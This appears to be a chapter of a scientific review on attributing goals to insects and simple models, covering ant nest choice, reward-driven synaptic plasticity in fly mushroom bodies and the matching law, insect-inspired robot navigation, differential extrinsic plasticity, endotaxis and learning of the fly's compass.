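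Passing a decoy test also does not show that a colony has one fixed ranking of nests. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, gave ten small colonies pairs of nests that differed in brightness, height and entrance width. Earlier studies had found that these ants prefer dark, tall nests with narrow entrances. In two of the tests, the colonies almost always chose the darker nest, whatever its other features. But when only height differed, they tended to prefer the shorter nest, contrary to the researchers' expectation. A colony's ranking may therefore depend on its circumstances, or the earlier ranking may not apply to every population. Chan and colleagues did not test whether the preferences were circular.

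### Whose objective is it?

We could assign the objective to the unit that chooses or to the unit that benefits, and in social insects these are often different. A honeybee worker decides when to leave the flowers, and efficiency predicts its decision, but the argument for why efficiency evolved depends on how much food the hive can store. The right unit is therefore the worker for predicting crop loads and the hive for explaining their function.

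For nest choice, the colony is a better unit to model than the individual ant. The colony benefits from a good nest, and in Sasaki and Pratt's experiment its choices fit a stable preference, while the isolated ant's did not. The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of the ant, because a scout in nature is usually part of a process that other ants can correct. We can infer little from the ant's inconsistency alone about how well it does its normal job.

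A colony stuck on a long trail would benefit from the shorter route, but an objective of finding the shortest route fails to predict what the colony does. The fork formula, which is a local rule, predicts it correctly. The objective still describes what the trail system is good for under typical conditions.

Sarosiek proposes the term "quasi intentionality" for purposeful organisation in a system whose members have no representation of the overall goal. She illustrates it with simulated ants that build barriers of pine needles using local rules, and looks for signs of anticipation, adaptation and retention in the colony. The simulation shows how such patterns could arise. It can't show that real colonies anticipate anything, because she built the anticipation in by giving the ants a low threshold for starting work. A colony can also have a stable preference for one nest without a representation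 of that nest anywhere in the colony.

Ross's match between one insect and one agent therefore works quite well for a bee deciding when to fly home but fails for an ant colony choosing a nest. In the ants' case, the agent with consistent preferences is the colony, which Ross would count as an agent only by extension.

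## Synaptic rules that learn from reward

An animal can learn to collect more reward although none of its synapses has access to the total, a puzzle like that of the ant colony choosing a branch. A **plasticity rule** is an equation for how a synapse's strength changes with the activity around it. Some of these rules can improve the whole animal's return using only the activity at each synapse and one reward signal shared by all synapses.

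### How a local rule can increase reward

Consider an animal that repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A pays 1 unit of reward and action B pays nothing. A single synapse of strength *w* sets the probability of choosing A:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)).

After each choice, the synapse changes by

Δ*w* = *r*(*a* − *p*),

where *r* is the reward, and *a* is 1 if the animal chose A and 0 if it chose B. At *w* = 0, the animal chooses A half the time. When it does, the synapse gains 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. When it chooses B there is no reward, so nothing changes. The average change is therefore 0.25.

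The animal's expected reward per choice is *p*, since only A pays. The slope of *p* as *w* increases is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also 0.25 at *w* = 0. The two match at every other strength too:

| Strength *w* | Probability of A | Change after choosing A | Average change, and slope of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

If A yields a reward of *r*ᴬ and B yields *r*ᴮ, both quantities become *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ). The synapse therefore strengthens on average if A yields the larger reward and weakens if B does, although the rule includes no comparison of the two rewards.

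The same reasoning works for many synapses. If *p* depends on the sum of each synapse's strength multiplied by its input *x*ᵢ, the rule for synapse *i* becomes *r*(*a* − *p*)*x*ᵢ. On average, each synapse's strength then changes in proportion to the slope of reward with respect to that strength, and together these changes move the animal towards more reward.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward leaves the average change the same but can make learning much steadier. Suppose choice A gives a reward of 11 and choice B a reward of 10. At *w* = 0, the synapse gains 5.5 after A and loses 5 after B, so its strength swings widely even though the average gain is only 0.25. If we first subtract 10.5 from each reward, the synapse gains 0.25 after either choice.

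The result depends on several assumptions. The animal must vary its choices to learn how much reward the other action brings. The synapse needs a signal for *a* − *p*, the difference between what the animal just did and what it does on average, and a trace of that signal must last until the reward arrives. The changes must also be small, because the slope describes only what happens near the current strength. Even then, the animal may end up with a policy that is better than all similar policies but not the best overall.

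Finally, the rule assumes that choosing an action does not change the reward that either action will give later. This assumption fails when a bee empties a flower, and it also fails in the task that researchers have used to study reward learning in flies.

### Odours, outputs and dopamine

In the mushroom body, the relevant synapses run from odour cells, called Kenyon cells, to output cells. Each odour activates only a small share of the odour cells. Some output cells promote approach and others promote avoidance. Dopamine cells release dopamine at these synapses, and when an odour cell is active at about the same time, its synapse onto the output cell weakens.

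Weakening a synapse can make an odour attractive because reward dopamine goes mainly to output cells that promote avoidance. Suppose an odour drives an approach cell and an avoidance cell equally, at 10 units each. If pairing the odour with sugar cuts the drive to the avoidance cell to 6, the balance favours approach by 4 units. Punishment instead weakens the drive to the approach cell.

In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) confirmed that flies need this mechanism to learn which of two odours brings reward. They removed one type of dopamine receptor from the odour cells of six flies. These flies showed no detectable learning, while seven control flies came to prefer the rewarded odour.

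The fly's rule is simpler than the one in the derivation. Current evidence suggests that the output cell's activity does not affect how the synapse changes, so the synapse has no direct signal for *a* − *p*. But in a task where a fly must enter an odour to get a reward, the active odour cells already reflect its choice. The rule then lacks only a comparison with an average, which could come from the reward signal instead.

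Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, found that activating all of these neurons made flies feed less and avoid the place where it happened, yet cues present at the time became attractive later. A fly can therefore learn to approach an odour from a signal that it avoids, so activity in its reward dopamine neurons does not by itself show that the fly wants whatever activated them.

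### How a broadcast signal reaches the right synapses

If a reward signal reaches a whole region of the brain, something has to limit its effect to the synapses involved in the choice. In *Conditional modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for olfactory learning*, Cassenaer and Laurent (2012) studied this in living locusts with octopamine, a chemical thought to signal reward in insects.

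They stimulated odour cells at two sites connected to the same output cell, 300 milliseconds apart. An electric current made the output cell fire within 25 milliseconds of the stimulation at one site but not the other. One second after each pairing, they injected a tiny amount of octopamine. After five pairings, the connection from the paired site had weakened, while the other, which had received the same octopamine, had not changed.

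When two connected cells fired in close succession, the connection could strengthen or weaken depending on which cell fired first, but with octopamine it only weakened. Firing together seems to leave a temporary tag on a synapse, and octopamine then acts only on tagged synapses. This would let reward change those synapses even when it arrives after the activity that led to it.

The effect was also specific to the odour paired with octopamine. When Cassenaer and Laurent injected octopamine during an odour, the output cell's response to that odour fell in 16 of 18 cases. The response to other odours hardly changed until they too had been paired with octopamine.

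The synaptic change depends on the output cell's firing in the locust, but apparently not in the fly. The locust experiments did not test whether the animals' behaviour changed, so they show how a broadcast signal can have a local effect, but not that a locust uses this mechanism to get more food.

### A circuit for learning and forgetting

Weakening alone would soon use up the available range, because a synapse cannot fall below zero. Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body*, proposed a rule that also lets synapses recover and strengthen:

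Δ*w* = *δ*(*k* + *w* − 1).

Here *k* is the activity of the odour cell, *w* is the strength of its synapse onto an output cell, and 1 is the synapse's resting strength. The factor *δ* combines the effects of the dopamine cells that reach that output cell, and it can be positive or negative because different dopamine receptors have opposite effects. With *δ* set at 0.5 or −0.5 for illustration, the rule gives:

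| *δ* | Odour cell | Strength before | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | active (*k* = 1) | 1 | −0.5 | weakening |
| −0.5 | silent (*k* = 0) | 0.5 | +0.25 | recovery towards rest |
| +0.5 | active | 1 | +0.5 | strengthening |
| +0.5 | silent | 1.5 | +0.25 | further strengthening |
| +0.5 | silent | 0.5 | −0.25 | further weakening |

Dopamine can therefore alter a memory even when its odour is absent. In the second row it erases an earlier change, and in the last two rows it enlarges one, which could make a brief memory last.

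Gkanias and colleagues put this rule into a model circuit of six output cells and six dopamine cells, half for attraction and half for avoidance. All 12 correspond to identified cells in the fly. When the simulated fly smells an odour and gets a shock, the circuit works as follows:

1. The shock activates a dopamine cell that weakens the odour's drive to an attraction cell.
2. That attraction cell normally inhibits an avoidance cell, which now becomes more active. The fly has a short-term memory to avoid the odour.
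3. The avoidance cell activates a second dopamine cell, which strengthens the odour's drive to a long-term avoidance cell.
4. The long-term cell keeps the second dopamine cell active, which strengthens the memory further. It also activates a third dopamine cell, which weakens the opposite long-term memory and clears the short-term one.

A matching set of cells does the same for reward. The circuit's outputs are therefore part of its own teaching signal, so it can keep learning after the shock ends.

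The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the results of 92 experiments in which researchers silenced or activated particular cells during learning, so they account for about 58% of the variation in those results. The long-term part of the model is less well supported, because Gkanias and colleagues list only anatomical evidence for its connections. The cells touch, but nobody had shown that they affect each other in the way the model requires.

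### Learning from prediction errors

Another way to stop learning from running to its limit is to make the teaching signal shrink as the animal learns. A standard equation in psychology, the Rescorla-Wagner model, does this:

Δ*V* = *α*(*λ* − *V*),

where *V* is the reward that a cue predicts, *λ* is the reward that arrives, and *α* sets the speed of learning. The difference *λ* − *V* is the **prediction error**. If *λ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, a prediction that starts at zero rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Once the animal fully expects the reward, it has nothing more to learn from it.

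A synapse in the mushroom body has no direct access to *V*, so the dopamine cells would have to calculate the error. *Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior in a spiking model* (Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could work in fruit fly larvae. In its model of one side of the brain, 72 odour cells connect to two output cells, one for approach and one for avoidance. Both output cells send signals back to the dopamine cells.

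At first, the feedback from the two output cells cancels out, so the reward dopamine cell responds to sugar alone. Each time it fires, it weakens a synapse by

Δ*w* = −*αeR*,

where *R* is the dopamine signal and *e* is a trace that the odour cell leaves behind and that fades with time. As the avoidance cell's response to the odour falls, the feedback becomes unbalanced and increasingly inhibits the dopamine cell. The difference between the two outputs acts as the expected reward, and the dopamine signal becomes the reward received minus the reward expected.

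When Jürgensen and colleagues switched the feedback off, the preference for the odour quickly rose to its maximum, at which the avoidance cell stopped firing. With feedback on, the preference levelled off before reaching that maximum, and a stronger reward made it level off higher. Another rule slowly returned each synapse to its original strength whenever its output cell fired, so the preference faded if the odour kept arriving without sugar.

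The fading trace also let the model learn when sugar began 10 to 30 seconds after the odour, but not when the delay was long. Larvae behave similarly, although their trace seems to last slightly longer.

The two models differ on what dopamine does when there is no odour. In the incentive circuit it can restore or exaggerate an old memory, whereas in the larval model it has no direct effect on a synapse whose trace has faded. Gkanias and colleagues think the fly data favour the incentive circuit on this point. The larval model shows that known wiring could produce prediction errors, which is weaker evidence than recordings of dopamine cells responding less to a reward as it becomes expected.

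Even if flies calculate an expectation like this, it represents only how much reward to expect, not whether the reward is sugar or something else. It therefore could not by itself make a fly lose interest in an odour whose reward had become worthless (outcome devaluation).

### Flies that match

Rajagopalan and colleagues looked for signs of expectation in flies' choices. A single fly walked in a Y-shaped arena. The arm where it stood contained clean air, and the other two each contained a different odour. When the fly reached the end of an odour arm, a flash of light activated its sugar-sensing neurons. This rewarded the fly without filling it up, so it could make hundreds of choices.

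The rewards were baited, so a reward that became available at an odour stayed there until the fly collected it. Eighteen flies each made 240 choices in three blocks of 80, with different chances of reward in each block. The flies roughly followed the **matching law**, which Richard Herrnstein formulated in 1961. Under this law, an animal divides its choices between options in the same proportion as the rewards it gets from them. A fly that has received 30 rewards from odour A and 10 from odour B should have chosen A three times as often as B. The flies chose the more rewarding odour slightly less often than the law predicts, as many other animals do.

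The animals' choices depended on many earlier rewards, and a model with a memory of about seven trials fitted them best. The animals were not simply repeating rewarded choices and switching after unrewarded ones, because that rule predicted less switching than they showed. After a block changed, they took 15 to 20 trials to settle into new proportions of choices.

Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung had already proved that a certain type of plasticity rule leads to matching. In a **covariance rule**, the change in a synapse depends on how reward and neural activity vary together. One version is

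Δ*w* ∝ *k*(*r* − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the average of recent rewards. (In the fly the change has the opposite sign, because weakening a synapse makes an odour more attractive.) If odour A pays more than average, its synapses change in the direction that makes the fly choose it more. If it pays less, they change the other way. They stop changing on average only when each odour the fly still chooses pays the same per choice:

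rewards from A / choices of A = rewards from B / choices of B.

Rearranging this gives the matching law. Without the subtraction, every reward pushes the synapses in the same direction. Both odours' synapses eventually reach their limit, and the fly then chooses the odours about equally.

If dopamine neurons normally signal *r* − *r̄*, then activating them directly with light should replace that signal with a constant one and disrupt the matching. Rajagopalan and colleagues tested this in 26 flies. The flies' choices followed the rewards much less closely, as the model without an expectation had predicted. In a simpler arena, activating dopamine neurons produced about as much learning as activating sugar neurons, so a weaker reward alone does not explain the result.

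The experiment is good evidence that something between the sugar neurons and the synapses takes expected reward into account. It does not show how, because the researchers did not record from the dopamine cells. A rule without expectation fitted some of the 18 flies better, and these flies tended to match less well.

### Inferring the rule from choices

Rajagopalan and colleagues could compare only rules that ignore a synapse's current strength. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, developed a method without this restriction and applied it to data from the same 18 flies. They wrote the rule as a sum of many terms, such as reward, odour activity, synaptic strength and products of these. A simulated network used this rule to learn from a fly's trials, and a computer adjusted the size of each term until the network's choices resembled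 the fly's.

The product of odour activity and reward again had a large effect. According to the method, synapses also lose some strength over time, slightly more slowly than the flies learned. Including this forgetting clearly improved the fit.

Forgetting could also explain why synapses do not reach their limit. If reward pushes a synapse one way and decay pulls it back, the synapse can settle in between without any signal of expected reward. When Mehta and colleagues included decay in both models, the one with expectation still fitted most flies better, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.067). The evidence for expectation therefore comes more from the dopamine experiment than from the fit to choices.

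The method can't always identify a single rule. If a cell's activity is always 0 or 1, for example, squaring it changes nothing, so no record of choices can show whether the brain squares it. The researchers expect that enough varied data would settle such cases. For now, the flies' choices narrow down the possible rules, just as an animal's behaviour narrows down its possible reward functions.

### Why matching is not maximising

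When each action has a fixed payoff, a covariance rule does the same as the rule derived at the start of this section, because the average of *r*(*a* − *p*) is the covariance between reward and choice. Rajagopalan and colleagues point out that such a rule would lead a fly to choose only the better odour if uncollected rewards did not stay available.

Baiting changes this because it makes the value of an odour depend on how often the fly visits it. Suppose odour A pays on half of all visits, whatever the fly does. Odour B is baited, with a 20% chance on each trial that a reward becomes available if none is waiting. If the fly chooses at random and goes to B on a fraction *q* of trials, the chance of finding a reward there is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*q*). This gives:

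| Share of visits to B | Reward per visit to A | Reward per visit to B | Reward per trial overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | – | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.521 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.417 |

The fly gets the most reward when about 10% of its visits are to B. At that share, a visit to B yields more reward than a visit to A, so a covariance rule increases the visits to B. The increase stops at 25%, where both odours yield the same reward per visit and the fly is matching. The fly then gets exactly as much reward as it would have got by never visiting B. This happens because the rule responds to the reward from each visit but does not account for how each visit lowers the value of the next.

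An observer who assumed that this fly was maximising its sugar intake would predict too few visits to odour B, and might then conclude that the fly likes B for its own sake. Systematic mistakes of this kind mislead inverse reinforcement learning. The plasticity rule explains the extra visits without assuming that the fly has any such liking.

In the real experiment, both odours were baited, which makes the two goals much harder to separate. If the chances of a new reward are 80% and 20%, a fly choosing at random gets the most rewards by choosing the better odour about 94% of the time, which is also the share at which it matches. It would then get 0.81 rewards per trial, and visiting the poorer odour on exactly every tenth trial would raise this only to about 0.83.

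The assumption that the fly maximises its reward therefore predicts behaviour well in some tasks and poorly in others, while the covariance rule covers both. We could say instead that the fly's goal is to equalise the average reward per choice across its options. The synapses return to matching after the rewards change, so matching would count as a goal on Heylighen's attractor model if we leave aside his other conditions. But nothing in the circuit has to represent the equality of the rewards.

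### Learning which way to face

Reward and punishment can also change an insect's goal angle. In *A neural circuit architecture for rapid learning in goal-directed navigation*, Dan, Hulse and colleagues (2024) propose that flies use their sense of direction to build a representation of a goal as they learn. The experiment first appeared in a 2021 version of the study, *Flexible control of behavioral variability mediated by an internal representation*.

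The researchers held each fly in place inside a screen that turned as the fly tried to steer. Horizontal bars were high in two opposite quarters of the screen and low in the other two. A laser heated the fly whenever it faced one of the two patterns. Within minutes, the flies spent more time facing the safe pattern, and they kept doing so after the heating stopped.

The flies held their course for longer and turned back more reliably at one preferred heading than at the identical view behind them. If they had only learned to avoid a pattern, they should have treated the two safe quarters alike, because both looked the same. A single goal heading would explain the preference for one side, but not why the flies also showed a weaker preference for the other.

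In this symmetrical scene, the bump of compass-cell activity that represents the fly's heading sometimes jumped by 180°. After a jump, a fly steering towards its one goal angle would end up facing the opposite safe quarter. Flies without working compass cells could not adjust their preferences in response to the heat.

In the researchers' model, the comparison between heading and goal is built in. In new surroundings, the fly must learn both how its compass lines up with the scene and which heading to take as its goal, at the same time. Learning can still be fast because the fly does not have to learn how to steer. Flies that never felt the heat also had a preferred heading, so punishment shifted an existing goal heading instead of creating one. The flies learned a direction in which they had stayed cool, which is a more modest goal than finding safety.

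### An agent built from two brain regions

Lu and Webb (2026), in *An efficient insect-inspired approach for visual point-goal navigation*, combined simplified models of the central complex and the mushroom body to steer a simulated robot through buildings. The central complex compares the robot's heading with the direction of its destination. The mushroom body learns which views come before a collision and steers the robot away from them.

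The mushroom body has 32,000 odour cells, which here respond to images, and two output cells, one for each side. Every synapse onto the output cells starts at strength 1. If the robot hits something on its left, the synapses onto the left output cell from the 320 cells that were active just before the collision weaken by

Δ*w* = −*αw*.

The robot then turns by its heading error plus *π*(*z*ᴸ − *z*ᴿ), where *z*ᴸ and *z*ᴿ are the average strengths of the active synapses on each side, and a negative angle means a right turn. With *α* = 0.5, a single collision on the left would halve *z*ᴸ for that view, so the robot would add a 90° right turn the next time it saw that view. When the robot gets free of an obstacle, a reward signal weakens synapses on the opposite side.

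Lu and Webb tested the agent on 100 tasks in Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real interiors. On its first attempt, with no earlier training, it reached the destination 84% of the time. Its path score was 0.48, where a failure scores zero and a success scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

Three of seven rival systems did better than the insect-inspired agent, with success rates of 96% to 100% and path scores of 0.77 to 0.93, after training on 1.5 to 7.5 billion images. The other four succeeded 9% to 79% of the time. Lu and Webb took these figures from earlier papers, and the conditions were not all equal. For example, two of the seven had noisy images and had to estimate their position, whereas the insect-inspired agent always received its exact position and direction.

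Learning contributed less to the first attempt than one might infer from the overall score. With the mushroom body removed, the agent still steered towards its destination and backed away after collisions, and did about as well as two of the trained systems. Learning made it succeed more often but hardly improved its path score. The benefit was clearer over repeated attempts at the same task, when the full agent found better routes and collided less.

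Repeated learning also required a second signal. After each attempt, the agent kept its recent synaptic changes only if its path score had improved. When it kept them all, it became too cautious and sometimes got trapped, because it saw obstacles where there were none. The rule applied at each collision uses only local activity and a broadcast signal, but whether the resulting changes are kept depends on the score for the whole trip.

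The learning also does not change the agent's goal. The experimenters supply the coordinates of the destination, and the mushroom body learns only what to avoid on the way there. An insect that discovers food has to acquire those coordinates itself.

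## Synaptic rules that learn without reward

The plasticity rules in the previous section all use a signal for reward or punishment. Networks that follow rules without such a signal can still learn to crawl, map a maze or keep track of which way they are facing. An observer might naturally credit these networks with goals.

### Linking one movement to the next

Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, proposed **differential extrinsic plasticity** (DEP) and tested it on simulated robots. A single layer of synapses connects sensors, which measure the angle of each joint, to the motors that move the joints. In its simplest form, the command to motor *i* is

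*y*ᵢ = tanh(Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ),

where *x*ⱼ is the reading from sensor *j* and *C*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the synapse between them. The tanh function keeps every command between −1 and 1.

Donald Hebb's well-known local rule strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Robots that followed this rule settled into a fixed position and stopped moving. DEP uses changes in activity instead, and it replaces the motor command with what the body actually did. If each motor moves one joint, the rule is

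*τ* d*C*ᵢⱼ/d*t* = *v*′ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *C*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is the speed of joint *j*, *v*′ᵢ is the speed of joint *i* a moment later, and *τ* sets how slowly the synapse changes. The synapse therefore drifts towards the recent average of *v*′ᵢ*v*ⱼ.

If joint *j* moves at a speed of 0.2 and joint *i* then moves at 0.3, the product is 0.06, so a synapse that starts at zero becomes stronger. It would strengthen by the same amount if someone had pushed joint *i* while its motor did nothing. *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control* explains that the rule infers what the motors would have had to do to produce the movement, and that the difference between this and what they did captures the effect of the surroundings.

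Sensor readings drive the motors, the motors and any outside forces move the joints, and this movement changes both the synapses and the next readings. A further step rescales the synapses to a fixed overall strength. Movement dies out if this strength is too low and becomes chaotic if it is too high. In between, a small push can grow into a lasting rhythm. In some experiments, Der and Martius rescaled all the synapses together, which is not a local operation because it depends on the strength of every synapse.

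They also explain how a rhythm can sustain itself. Suppose two joints swing in a steady cycle, with the second a quarter of a cycle behind the first, and the "moment later" in the rule is a twelfth of a cycle. If we ignore the tanh, the rescaled synapses give the commands

*y*₁ = 0.87*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂

*y*₂ = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.87*x*₂.

When the joints are at (1, 0), the synapses send them to (0.87, 0.5), and from there to (0.5, 0.87). These are the next two points of the same cycle, so the movement has created synapses that keep it going. The same argument applies to faster and slower cycles, and it gives no reason to rank one cycle above another.

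### From crawling to shaking bottles

Der and Martius set every synapse to zero in a simulated humanoid robot with 18 motors and let it fall to the ground. The impact set off small movements, which grew until the robot was swaying its hips. After a long series of other movements, it crawled forwards. The shape of its legs made crawling backwards harder, and weaker arms led to a lower crawl.

They also attached the robot's hands to the cranks of a heavy wheel, and the robot eventually turned it steadily. When they attached two robots to the same wheel, the robots' movements synchronised, although each could sense the other only through the forces on its own joints.

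A six-legged robot modelled on a stick insect needed more help to walk. Its front and back were almost symmetrical, and in most experiments it swayed or jumped on the spot. The researchers then gave it delayed copies of some sensor readings and specified by hand which joints should tend to move together or in opposition. The robot began to walk within seconds and went through several gaits, including the tripod gait common in insects. The rule contained no instruction to walk, but the researchers had built in part of the coordination walking requires.

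*Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* (Der and Martius, 2017) describes a real robot arm with nine working artificial muscles, controlled by a slightly modified version of the rule. The arm swung a hanging weight in circles, shook a half-filled bottle more or less lengthwise, turned a wheel and wiped a table with a brush. Der and Martius suggest that by responding differently to each object, the arm in a sense recognises it. A simpler explanation is that each object exerts different forces on the arm, and the rule amplifies whichever movements produce the most regular response.

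### Does the robot keep any outcome?

Der and Martius describe the behaviour as "seemingly purposeful". Their experiments include several disturbances, which can test whether the robots return to an outcome or keep trying to reach it:

| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| Mild disturbances while the real arm turns a wheel | The arm keeps turning it |
| An outside force reverses the simulated wheel | The robot soon turns the wheel in the new direction |
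| The six-legged robot gets its front legs stuck | It changes from a trot to a tripod gait |
| A strong disturbance to the six-legged robot | It moves in a different way afterwards |
| Someone holds the real arm still | The arm stops |
| Someone moves the real arm rhythmically | The arm resists at first, then adopts the rhythm |
| Someone shortens the string of the hanging weight | The circular swinging breaks down immediately |

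The first result passes a weak version of the attractor test, because the movement survives a small disturbance. But a robot whose goal was to turn the wheel one way would have resisted the reversal. It is also hard to argue that the goal was to turn the wheel either way, because no part of the network represents the wheel, and the real arm makes no lasting effort to move when someone holds it.

The rule tends to preserve a regular relation between the movements of the joints. Many different movements have such a relation, so a disturbance can replace one movement with another. These experiments give no reason to think that the behaviour is purposeful, although it seems so. A description of related work, *sweeping behaviorspace*, calls this kind of exploration "goal-free" and treats each behaviour as an attractor of the brain, body and environment together.

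*DEP-RL* (2022) notes that small perturbations strongly affect which behaviour DEP settles into. It combines DEP with a policy trained on reward, and this policy pushes the system out of repetitive cycles. DEP can therefore supply coordinated movements while reward determines which ones are useful.

Der and Martius leave open whether any animal uses the rule. They point out that insects can reorganise their gait after losing a leg, and that DEP would make this possible without a special mechanism. This is a reason to look for the rule in insects, but it is not evidence that they have it.

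### Following an odour made by the brain

A model called **endotaxis** gives a simulated animal something much closer to a destination. Many animals find food by moving in the direction in which its smell gets stronger. In endotaxis, the brain produces a signal that grows stronger near a resource, and the animal follows this signal as it would a smell.

Each place in the model has a cell that fires when the animal is there and activates a matching **map cell**. When the animal walks from one place to the next, the two map cells are active in quick succession, and the synapses between them strengthen in both directions, even without a reward. After the animal has walked every path, the strengthened synapses show which places are connected.

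The activity *v*ᵢ of map cell *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *γ*(*u*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ),

where *u*ᵢ is 1 if the animal is at place *i* and 0 otherwise, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the animal has learned a path between places *i* and *j*. The coupling *γ* sets how much activity spreads from each cell to the next.

A **goal cell** learns where a resource is. When the animal finds water, synapses from the active map cells onto the water goal cell strengthen. This step depends on finding something valuable, so only the map is learned without a reward-like signal.

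Suppose four places, A to D, lie in a line, with water at D and a coupling of 0.1. When the animal is at A, B's map cell is about a tenth as active as A's, C's a hundredth and D's a thousandth. In the simplest case, the goal cell has one synapse, from D's map cell. In the full model, it also acquires weaker synapses from the map cells of nearby places. Scaled so that the signal at the water is 1, the two versions give:

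| Animal's location | Goal signal with one synapse | Goal signal in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| D (water) | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| A | 0.001 | 0.004 |

An animal at B that tries both neighbouring places will find a stronger signal at C. By repeating this at each place, it takes the shortest route without planning it. If a new path opens between A and D, the one-synapse signal at A rises from 0.001 to about 0.1 as soon as the animal has walked the path, and the goal cell's synapses do not have to change.

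### How far the signal reaches

The signal weakens so quickly that noise can hide it. In many of their simulations, the researchers set the noise at 1% of the strongest signal. On a longer line, an animal four steps from water would choose between one-synapse signals of 0.001 and 0.00001. The difference is far smaller than the noise of 0.01, so the animal would often go the wrong way.

Stronger coupling carries the signal further, but above a critical value the signal no longer reflects distance. In a branching maze, the critical value was about 0.38, and the highest useful coupling was 0.34. Even below the critical value, the signal can have a false peak that traps the animal.

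The researchers based this maze on a real one with 63 three-way junctions that they had used to study mice. After exploring at random, a simulated animal with 1% noise always took the shortest route to places within nine steps, and nearly always did at the maximum distance of 12. Random walking took about 100 times as long. On a ring of 50 places, the animal reliably found the shortest route from ten steps away with 0.5% noise, but from only five steps away with 10% noise.

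Real mice could leave the maze directly on their first visit, skipping detours they had made on the way in. Endotaxis reproduces this because it learns each path in both directions and can store the entrance as a goal before exploration begins.

The simulated animals also pass a demanding test of goal-directedness by finding their way to the goal after being moved to arbitrary places in the maze. The displaced desert ant fails this test at its own nest entrance. The goal "reach the water" therefore predicts what an endotaxis animal does after being moved, as long as it knows its surroundings and the signal is stronger than the noise.

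The model assumes that the animal already has cells for recognising places when it arrives, and the best coupling depends on the layout of the surroundings. The basic version never forgets a path that has become blocked, and an added forgetting rule took several hundred steps to erase one. The model also doesn't specify what decides whether the animal follows its signal for water, food or home. The journal judged the evidence for the concept convincing but noted that the concept's relation to similar hypotheses could be clearer.

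The researchers suggest that an insect's mushroom body could carry out endotaxis. Its odour cells connect with one another and could serve as map cells if each odour marked a place, while its output cells could serve as goal cells. The anatomy is known, but this use of it is only proposed, and the researchers tested endotaxis only in simulation. Reward is also best known for weakening synapses onto output cells, whereas a goal cell's synapses have to strengthen.

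Endotaxis is designed for places joined by distinct paths, such as tunnels, and it can use only paths the animal has already taken, so it could not explain how desert ants took a new shortcut between two feeders. It might suit an insect that follows familiar routes through vegetation, but researchers would have to find the map and goal signals in the insect's brain.

### Tuning the fly's compass

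A fly's compass cells have to follow its turns even in darkness. If the activity bump moved only 90° for every 100° the fly turned, it would be off by 100° after ten such turns in the same direction. The connections that move the bump therefore need to have precise strengths.

Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, proposed a local rule that could tune them. In their model, each compass cell receives visual information in one part and signals from other compass cells and from turning cells in another. Synapses in the second part change by

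Δ*w* = *η*(*r* − *r̂*)*P*,

where *r* is the cell's actual firing rate, *r̂* is the rate predicted from the signals in the second part alone, *P* is the effect of the activity arriving at the synapse, and *η* sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a cell fires 100 times a second with help from vision, while the other signals predict 60. The error is 40, so the active synapses strengthen. If the prediction were 120, they would weaken. Vision provides the training signal, and once the predictions are accurate, the turning signals can move the bump without vision.

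The network started with random connections and trained on simulated turns in the light. Its average error was small at first, but only because its cells were barely active. The error rose as a clear bump formed, began to fall after about an hour, and settled at a low value after about 20 simulated hours.

Vafidis and colleagues tested the trained network in 1,000 simulated trials without vision. After a minute, most of its estimates were within 60° of the true heading. Based on the error growth they report, the standard deviation at that point was about 38°. It rose to about 70° on average when they added random variation to the learned connections, so precise tuning made a large difference.

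The model's learned connections resemble the known wiring of the fly's compass, and both the model and real flies track very slow turns poorly. The researchers examined 16 compass cells in a connectome and found that visual inputs arrive in different places from the inputs that signal turning, as the rule requires. But the model is more accurate than real flies, and the researchers did not observe the proposed synaptic changes in a fly.

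An experiment with adult flies gives some reason for doubt. Changing how fast the visual scene moved as the flies turned did not significantly affect how their compass later tracked turns in darkness. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that the connections may be easier to change in younger flies, but nobody had tested this. Their model predicts that flies deprived of vision during development will have an inaccurate compass in darkness.

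### What an observer would call the goal

We can compare the three models by what they keep constant, what they represent and which goal an observer would probably attribute to them:

| Model | What it tends to keep constant | What it represents | Likely description of its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential extrinsic plasticity | A regular relation between joint movements | Joint positions and how movements follow one another | Crawling or turning a wheel |
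| Endotaxis | Arrival at the resource from different starting places | Paths between places and closeness to a resource | Reaching water |
| Compass learning | Agreement between predicted and actual firing | The direction the fly is facing | Knowing its true heading |

The likely description of the compass is subtly wrong, because the learning rule makes the turning signals agree with vision. This produces an accurate compass only if vision is accurate. When Vafidis and colleagues reversed the turns signalled by the simulated visual scene, the network learned to move its bump the wrong way. An observer could distinguish agreement with vision from accuracy by changing the scene, but not by watching the network in normal surroundings.

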